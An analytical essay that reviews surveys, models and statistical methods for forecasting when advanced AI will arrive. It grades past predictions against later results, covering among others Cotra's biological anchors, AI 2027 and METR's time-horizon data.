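In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from late 2019, also put human-level AI at around 2060. In the 14 months after the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

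Researchers had good reason to change their minds, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average date moved by only one year.

These changes are more consistent than they look. The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for every occupation fell from 142 years to 93, so both fell by about a third. If the wait for a task six years away also fell by a third, or two years, its date would move only about one year earlier, because more than a year had passed between the surveys. Researchers may simply have decided that AI was advancing faster in general. Changing the estimated pace of a trend line also moves distant dates much further than near ones.

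An earlier survey had also produced dates near 2047. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of even odds by around 2040 to 2050, from a survey whose first results came out in 2014. The samples and questions differed, but researchers' dates moved later and then earlier again without clearly settling.

### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also ask about narrower achievements, some of which can be graded. In "Through a Glass Darkly", published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023, Scott Alexander reviewed the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and counted six that the experts had placed too early and six too late. The experts had correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best human players of the video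 game Angry Birds by 2023, and it hadn't.

The experts were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Their median dates implied that it would reach 11 by the end of 2023, and according to Alexander's list, it did reach 11. Only five of the milestones they predicted were among those reached. Picking 11 of the 32 at random would have matched about four on average.

The 2022 panel did much worse on the same list. AI reached nine milestones earlier than the panel's median forecasts and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the panel's 90% ranges. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the panel expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey ended and reached five more milestones, which the panel had placed four to ten years away.

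These counts are approximate because Alexander's tables for 2016 and 2022 differ on two milestones. The 2016 table marks transcribing speech as well as people do and building a 3D model from a video as achieved, but the 2022 table marks both as unachieved. Counting both as achieved in the 2022 results would make that panel look even worse. Removing them from the 2016 results would reduce the number of milestones reached earlier than expected from six to four.

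Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the current date. He compares this with Platt's law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. If respondents had kept the same waiting times, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but the median milestone moved by three years. The 2016 panel may therefore have been lucky that five or ten years was about right for many of the problems.

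Older predictions show a similar pattern. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined predictions of human-level AI going back decades and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. According to the philosopher Émile Torres, as reported in Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, research from 2012 found that experts' long-range predictions were no more accurate than the public's. But human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so anyone checking such predictions could rule out only the dates that had already passed and couldn't tell which of the later dates was closest.

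By the end of 2026, the 2016 panel's median dates will have passed for 28 of the 32 milestones. Fifteen of those dates are in 2026, so Alexander could not have counted those milestones as late in his 2023 review. He was therefore more likely to find forecasts that were too slow than ones that were too fast.

The clearest result since then is in mathematics. According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. That also meets the milestone of proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, which the 2016 panel expected in 2066 and the 2022 panel expected in 2037.

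The 2023 survey asked when AI would solve long-standing mathematics problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems. The pooled forecast was 27 years, or about 2050, the longest for any of the survey's 39 tasks, but the actual wait was three years. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, which counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year. Researchers had also expected robots to wire a new house ten years before AI solved such a problem.

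Other forecasts were closer but varied widely. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The median date in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question had only 17 forecasters and is stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

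This failure doesn't mean a trend line would have done better, because in 2023 there was no series of AI results on open mathematics problems to extend, and FrontierMath did not yet exist.

### Newer dates for general AI

LEAP's spring 2026 survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) more precisely. An AGI system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

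The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' middle range is 2039 to 2065.

These dates assume that the panelists agree by 2100, which has an 80% chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% points, or about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

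LEAP's target looks easier than AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, since it leaves out physical work and allows higher costs. The LEAP experts also answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress, yet their date was slightly later than AI Impacts' 2023 result of 2047. The two surveys have different respondents and pool the answers differently, and LEAP's date depends on when a majority of panelists will be convinced. It would be hard to tell from the two surveys whether expert opinion had moved earlier or later. Forecasts that use explicit models can be far earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

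Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted when "advanced AI" would exist, defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in at most 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster expected this in 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The median expert expected it in 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097.

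Another question used the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the judge of whether AGI existed.

| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI exists by | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

Over the four months of the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%. The AI specialists' spread grew by 35%, though only five of them answered. Discussion didn't bring everyone closer to agreement.

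The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages people to take the questions seriously, but a group that shares a mistake can still score well.

A follow-up survey a few months later gave much lower probabilities. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which is below the 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Bostrom might have a lower standard than the follow-up, which defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or a change in society just as large. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* treats answers within the follow-up as inconsistent too. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while about 38% agreed that it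 would arrive by the end of 2072. Two extra years can hardly explain the difference.

### Whether short-range accuracy identifies the right long-range view

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views on the risks by 2100, so short-range accuracy may not help readers choose among those views.

The comparison covered opinions on risk, not dates for AI, and nobody yet knows which opinions are right. Accurate short-range forecasters could prove better at long-range forecasting too, even if they currently disagree with one another.

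The test was also weak. With 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck in the short-range scores would make any real correlation look smaller. If luck explained 70% of the differences in those scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.16.

More short-range questions would help only if experts and superforecasters answered them differently. On many of the tournament's short-range questions, the two groups gave similar answers despite disagreeing strongly about the long run, so the outcomes can't show which group has the better long-range view. The groups did disagree about AI benchmarks, and the results were closer to the forecasts of the experts, who had expected faster progress. That is some evidence for the experts' earlier dates, but a forecaster can be right about the next two years of benchmark scores and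 still be wrong about what follows.

Short-range questions also mostly test a different skill from long-range ones. In the random-walk example, a misjudged slope adds little to the error one year ahead but is the main source of error ten years ahead. Someone can forecast well one year ahead by knowing the latest results and upcoming releases, without being good at judging how fast AI will improve over a decade.

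The tournament question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists will be informative only if AGI arrives early. If he does affirm it, the AI specialists' median forecast will have given that outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters' did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' 99% will be only slightly better than the specialists' 91%, and the disagreement about later decades will be almost as unsettled as before.

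## Quantitative models of when advanced AI will arrive

Models that calculate a date for advanced AI are easier to check than surveys because anyone can compare the growth rates they depend on with later data. They combine both kinds of forecasting, since the growth rates come from trends but people choose the point on the trend at which advanced AI would exist.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, was the most influential of these models. It estimates when companies will be able to afford enough compute to train a human-level AI.

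The first input is the compute this training would need with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could measure that, so Cotra estimated it from several biological quantities, called anchors. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, with versions for an AI that has to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Another was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible they seemed and combined them into one probability distribution. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, describes the compute requirement as the most subjective input.

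The other inputs are three trends: better algorithms reduce the compute needed, hardware gets cheaper, and companies spend more on their largest training runs. Multiplying their yearly growth factors gives the growth in *effective compute*, a measure that counts an algorithm that halves the compute needed as a doubling of compute. If human-level AI needs R times the effective compute of today's largest run, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is log R / log g years.

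GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, used about 10²³ operations. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander puts the remaining gap at about twelve orders of magnitude and gives Cotra's growth rate as 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 12/log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, until 2042. Cotra's median was about a decade later, partly because growth slows in the full model as spending approaches its limits.

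### The inputs that were wrong

Alexander takes the actual growth rates from a report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Each year, training compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold. Cotra had projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. She assumed that algorithms would improve by only 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%, which implies that she expected training compute to grow about 2.8-fold. She was close on spending and hardware prices but left out the growing length of training runs.

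The table corrects one input at a time in the simple twelve-order calculation. The dates are only illustrative, but the differences between them show how much each input matters.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Actual growth in compute, Cotra's algorithmic progress | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Cotra's growth in compute, actual algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
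| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

With compute growing fivefold a year, as in Epoch AI's latest estimate for language models, the last date would be 2030.

Cotra had based the 30% mainly on a single study, in which Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model, had halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year, but Cotra reduced it because she expected researchers to improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on general AI. In the simple calculation, the study's unchanged rate would have given 2038, about four years earlier than her reduced rate did. The rest of the error arose because the study tracked progress on matching AlexNet, which was an easy task by then. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more remains to discover.

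Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least. Even so, her model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model used single values instead of ranges for important inputs, including algorithmic progress. A range that included 200% a year would have raised the probability of early dates.

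The strange-looking anchors mattered less. Alexander reports that using only the anchor based on a human brain that plans over hours to days would barely change the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by 1.8 years at Cotra's growth rate and by one year at the actual rate. Misjudging algorithmic progress moved it by more than eight years, so, as with METR's data, an error in the trend's slope matters more than an error in its level.

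The requirement itself still can't be graded, and one part of it had no clear date. Cotra judged that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander quotes David Schneider-Joseph's objection that her comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. At 30% a year, algorithms improve by a factor of about 190 in twenty years, so the same figure can't be right for dates twenty years apart.

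In the comments on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure had largely determined the 2050s date in advance, and that if the algorithmic estimate had been higher, Cotra might have changed something else to keep the result respectable. Alexander thinks this unlikely, because there was hardly any other research she could have used. The reader replied that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she changed about five other things and attributed the move mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events. This shows that the model could have produced an earlier date without any new data, though it doesn't show bias.

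Crox also reran Davidson's model, which includes AI's own contribution to research, and got 2030. The faster growth rates alone brought the date forward to late 2034. The other four years came from Crox's estimate of how much AI research the models of 2024 could already automate, which was also a judgment.

### One model with three sets of inputs

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, the measured relationship between a language model's training compute and its errors in predicting text. It uses them to estimate how much training compute an AI would need to produce long pieces of work as good as a person's. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran this model with forecasts from the 2022 XPT instead of Epoch AI's own inputs.

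| Input or result | Epoch AI | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | roughly 150% to 250% |
| Algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 | about 0.48 |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 | |

The figures in the last column are approximate. The figure for algorithmic progress, a threefold improvement each year, comes from Epoch AI's data, so Epoch AI supplied both the best forecast and the figure used to grade it. The data also begin in 2020, before any of these forecasts were made. The spending figure is inferred from the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. If the price of compute halved every two years, spending on the largest runs would have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and even if the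 price halved every year, spending would have grown 2.5-fold.

Epoch AI's range contained the actual rate of algorithmic progress, while both tournament groups' forecasts were too low. All three underestimated spending, though Epoch AI was much closer. Epoch AI extrapolated its inputs from past trends, drawing partly on research published after the tournament closed in October 2022.

The tournament forecasters hadn't chosen these numbers as inputs to a model. Their spending rates are calculated from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so they might have expected a boom followed by a long plateau. But at 11% growth a year, the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024 would reach only about $530 million in 2050. Some forecasters argued that costs had stayed at around $10 million for years. One team cited Carey's argument that OpenAI's old compute trend would soon become unaffordable, but that argument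 didn't rule out slower growth.

The algorithmic question was about image recognition and was based on the same AlexNet study that had misled Cotra. One team calculated that extending the trend would give a total improvement of 382-fold by 2024, or about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Others expected improvement to return to a more normal pace or noticed that nobody was submitting new results to the study's leaderboard. Their forecasts may have been reasonable for image recognition and still too low for language models. A pure trend line would also have been too low for language models, since 0.23 is less than half the later figure.

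The model's median date was 29 years apart with Epoch AI's inputs and with the superforecasters' inputs, and growth in spending had the largest effect. Accepting the model's structure mattered even more. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. In the follow-up survey, Hadshar's group asked the superforecasters for that probability directly, defining the event as world economic growth above 15% in a year, and their median answer was 3.75%. They evidently didn't believe that reaching the required compute would transform the economy, so the model's forecast didn't represent their opinion even when it used their inputs.

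### AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, leading to superintelligence in 2027. The research behind it included a model based on METR's task time horizon instead of compute. The model started from the task length AI could handle at the time and extrapolated to a threshold at which AI would outperform the best human coders. The forecasters estimated the current doubling time from data but had to choose the threshold themselves.

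They also had to choose the shape of the curve. One version made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

d(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months.

As n grows without limit, this approaches 10d. With a first doubling of four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

There is an argument that AI's time horizon could become infinite by a finite date. An AI that could do everything people can do would not start to fail at any task length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity. Extending a task may also demand fewer new skills when the task is already long, since someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project.

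The pseudonymous critic titotal objected in 2025 that the choice of curve largely determined the forecast. Suppose the threshold is one working year, or 2,000 hours, and the first doubling takes four months. If AI's current time horizon were 1.5 minutes instead of 1.5 hours, the ordinary exponential would reach the threshold about two years later, but the accelerating curve only six months later. With the accelerating curve, what AI can do today therefore has little influence on the date. titotal also showed that several quite different curves fit METR's few data points, and found that a graph the forecasters had shared did not match their model.

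Eli Lifland, who led the modeling, admitted the mistake in the graph and agreed that the number of hand-chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. He defended the model because he thought nobody could forecast human-level AI by straightforward extrapolation alone. The team had also published three sets of estimates, with medians from about 2027 to 2032, so readers could see that the inputs mattered.

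Later data give a rough test of the curve. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 40 hours in November 2026, an average doubling time of 3.9 months. An exponential through those two points gives 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.6 for Opus 4.6. A curve through the same points in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last gives 3.9 and 5.8. METR's estimates were 5.3 and about 12 hours, so the ordinary exponential was closer both times. These estimates are too uncertain to rule out acceleration, but a one-time increase in the growth rate around 2024 would also explain the faster growth, without implying that doublings will keep getting shorter.

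### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* uses the year its writers considered most likely, but their median forecasts were later because of a long tail of later possibilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid self-improvement moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. He suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, so reality should probably have fallen somewhat behind it.

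*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated in August that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65% in February. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the August estimate no longer included the predictions for mid-2025 benchmark scores. Lifland and Kokotajlo had found one of those predictions especially poor. In the scenario, the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

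The overall grade combines very different results. Todd notes that the scenario predicted annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the 80% time horizon closely matched their 2025 model, at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run, but was only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty graph that readers saw.

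The weakest result was for how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. According to a comment at Second Thoughts, this speed-up advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace in the first grading. The main reason was that the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, so the starting point was lower than they had assumed. This measure matters more than most of the others because AI in the scenario reaches superintelligence by speeding up its own development. A high average grade that relies on revenue and benchmark scores is weaker evidence for that part of the scenario.

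Several political predictions also failed. The scenario predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. The scenario's boldest claims are about 2027, so the good grades so far cover only its least unusual predictions.

### The AI Futures Model in 2026

The same group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It also calculates how automation would then speed up further research.

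In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April their medians were mid 2028 and mid 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's revised measurements and new models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the threshold from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year.

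A simplified calculation shows what each change does. It starts from METR's published 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Current doubling time | Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | October 2031 | August 2029 |
| 4 months | 3 years | April 2030 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | 1 year | October 2029 | July 2028 |

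Assuming the faster growth rate brings the forecast date forward by 18 months if the doubling time is constant and by 11 months if growth is accelerating. Using the lower threshold brings it forward by six months and two months, respectively. Assuming accelerating growth instead of a constant doubling time brings it forward by 15 to 26 months. The choice of curve is the least certain of the three, and it matters about as much as the other two combined, or more.

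By August the forecasters listed the threshold and the curve as huge weaknesses. They weren't sure that any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, so they added two more methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assume uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

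Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table changes one number at a time, using other figures the forecasters mention.

| Changed input | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
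| Current uplift is 1.2, the top of the range from METR's trial | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04, the bottom of that range | May 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, from the staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

Disagreement about how much AI helps people work today moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much it helps them, and METR's trial probably underestimated the effect. A good measurement of the current effect would therefore improve this forecast more than further debate about the threshold.

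The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the methods aren't independent, since the same few people chose the inputs for each. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs for the full version. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the combined model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

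Less than three months later, all of them changed their minds, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

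The new forecast is that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029. Among the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

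Either the model failed at a forecast horizon of three months, or METR's estimate is wrong and the new dates depend on a mistake. The low end of METR's range is an acceleration by a factor of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, which the forecasters had tested as an estimate for May.

The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a longer wait usually think that progress in other fields will depend on collecting data there, and faster AI research might not remove that need. The new measurement doesn't cover this step, so the model's assumption about it is as uncertain as before.

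### How much of the date is extrapolation

These models extend trends, but two people using the same data can get dates many years apart. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test the models' main assumptions, as already happens with climate and economic models. This is possible because the inputs are explicit. Alexander, for example, traced Cotra's late date mainly to one growth rate. If a survey respondent answers 2060, nobody can tell which assumption led to that date.

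Whether a model counts as extrapolation also depends on how far ahead it is used. Starting from the 1.5-hour time horizon of April 2026 and a current doubling time of four months, the ordinary exponential gives 12 hours after one year and the accelerating curve gives about 16, a difference of less than two months of progress. The two curves reach a one-year time horizon 15 months apart. The data therefore largely determine a forecast of next year's measurement. A forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive is largely judgmental, because the forecaster has to choose both a curve and a threshold that the data can't yet supply.

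## How forecasting methods should change with the horizon

Forecasts for next year and for the 2040s probably need different methods. Up to a year ahead, it makes sense to extend the recent trend and adjust it for news. From one to three years ahead, a forecaster can give a range of forecasts based on several possible slopes. From three to ten years ahead, it is better to forecast what drives the trend, such as money, electricity and chips, and to assume slower growth where these run short. Beyond ten years, scenarios and conditional questions are more useful than a trend line.

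Nobody has tested these boundaries. The argument for them is that, in AI data, the main source of error changes with the horizon. A technology that improves more slowly would need later boundaries.

### Up to a year ahead

Over six months, the starting value matters more than the slope. From the same starting value, a line with the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports is only 1.7 times as high after six months as one with METR's 196-day estimate for the period since 2019. The usual factor-of-two error bars on a single model are wider than that. In a note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) considers task selection a more important source of uncertainty than any choice in the statistical analysis.

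A forecaster should start by checking that the latest value is current, since old starting values spoiled several of the survey forecasts for 2025 and 2026. METR's chart can also be out of date, because an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks and METR doesn't measure every model. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models that had no time horizon. Anyone forecasting the next point on the chart has to guess both which models METR will measure and how capable they will be.

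If people with early access to a model report its score shortly before release, the forecaster can use that score instead of the trend's value for the release date and continue the trend from there.

Forecasts of percentage scores also need a ceiling. If p is the score and c is the highest score any model could get, forecasters should extend the trend in ln(p/(c − p)) instead of ln(p/(1 − p)). If the score is 80% today and p/(c − p) doubles over the forecast period, the forecast is 89% with a ceiling of 100%, 87% with a ceiling of 95%, and 82% with a ceiling of 85%. When a benchmark is close to saturation, checking the unsolved questions for errors can be more useful than refining the slope.

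### One to three years ahead

After three years, forecasts based on METR's fast and slow slopes differ by a factor of 21, so choosing the wrong slope would produce a large error. There are reasonable arguments for both. *METR Time Horizons*, a response to METR's January 2026 update, predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November results showed no slowdown, but it could still come in 2027.

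Averaging forecasts reduces that risk. If two forecasts have the same error variance v, and their errors have correlation r, the error variance of their average is v(1 + r)/2. Averaging halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 5% if the correlation is 0.9. The same future shocks affect the errors of both trend lines for AI, so averaging two trend lines helps less than averaging forecasts from unrelated methods. It helps most when the true value lies between the two lines.

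The best-known evidence for averaging forecasts comes from the competitions that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run since 1982. Competitors extend thousands of data series, mostly from business and economics, and the organisers score them against withheld later values. In the third competition, which had 3,003 series, one entry averaged three simple methods: a flat line, a straight trend and a trend that fades. The average was more accurate overall than any of the three. The fourth competition, in 2018, had 100,000 series, and 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined several methods. The winner, a hybrid of a statistical method and a neural network, was almost 10% more accurate than the average of the three simple methods.

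These results don't apply directly to AI. The longest forecasts in the two competitions were for six years ahead, and only for yearly data. Probably few of the data series grew as fast as those for AI. The case for averaging several methods is strong, but a forecaster can't use the competitions to decide how much weight to give a four-month doubling time.

Averaging also hides disagreement. If a forecaster thinks the time horizon in three years will be either 1,900 hours or 41,000, a single forecast of 9,000 matches neither. It is better to give each slope a probability and keep the whole range. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows the benefit. Her median was too low, but November's result was at the edge of her range of 15 to 40 hours.

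### Trends that fade

The damped trend that Gardner and McKenzie developed makes each period's growth a fixed fraction of the last. If the latest value is L, the slope is b and the damping factor is φ, the forecast for h periods ahead is

L + b(φ + φ² + … + φʰ).

The forecast is a straight line when φ is 1 and levels off at L + bφ/(1 − φ) when φ is less than 1. In the third Makridakis competition, this second kind of forecast, called a damped trend, was more accurate on average than the straight line.

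For METR's measure, L is the logarithm of the time horizon. The table starts from 40 hours, the approximate time horizon in November 2026, and uses the slow slope of one doubling every 196 days.

| Yearly damping factor | After one year | After eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 145 hours | 1.2 million hours |
| 0.9 | 128 hours | 30,000 hours |
| 0.8 | 112 hours | 2,900 hours |

Damping a trend hardly changes a one-year forecast but greatly changes an eight-year one. METR's data can't show which damping factor is right, because growth hasn't started to slow.

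Damping would also have made recent forecasts worse. With a damping factor of 0.9, METR's seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given about 6 hours for November 2026 instead of 7.9, even further below the actual result. The competitions justify damping as a default for ordinary business data. For AI, a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect a slowdown, and the most obvious place to look for one is the resources behind the trend.

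### Three to ten years ahead

A driver-based forecast starts by projecting how much compute companies could use each year. The forecaster estimates how much their money, the chip supply and the available electricity would each allow, and takes the lowest figure. The forecaster then adds progress in algorithms and converts the result into a forecast of AI ability.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model for the last step. Becker works at METR. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. The model makes Y depend on A × C, or effective compute. If Y is proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ, then

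growth in Y = γ × (growth in C + growth in A),

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm.

The model also assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, that experiments need compute, and that new ideas get harder to find. Growth in A then settles at a constant multiple, k, of the growth in compute for experiments. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in steady proportions, this gives

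growth in Y = γ(1 + k) × growth in compute.

If compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates of about 0.45 for γ and about 0.95 for k, so γ(1 + k) is about 0.9.

One test of the relationship between compute and time horizon used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained by nearly the same methods. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. Correcting for models that had too much or too little training text for their size raised this to 95%. However, most of the time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the relationship flattened slightly for the largest models.

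Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections in their forecast, which imply that compute will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In their model, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the trend, and an 80% time horizon of one month seven years later than on the trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delay for a one-week time horizon increases from two years to seven.

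The forecast for one-week tasks was already far too late. Even without a slowdown, doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original 138 minutes would have reached 40 hours around January 2028, but the best models reached 40 hours by November 2026. The forecasting model started from a slope that was too shallow, and over such a short period a wrong slope matters more than a correct account of compute. The error doesn't refute the link between compute and ability, since the projected slowdown hadn't begun.

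At around three years, it becomes worth forecasting the drivers of the trend, such as compute, mainly because ignoring a slowdown in them starts to cause large errors. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months for two years, and then growth in compute falls from fivefold a year to threefold. According to the model, the doubling time would lengthen to 5.3 months. A forecast that ignored the slowdown would be too high by a factor of about 2 at three years and about 80 at eight years.

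Driver-based forecasts have weaknesses too. They depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. The forecasts also assume that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits the search for better algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Halving the growth in compute would then slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

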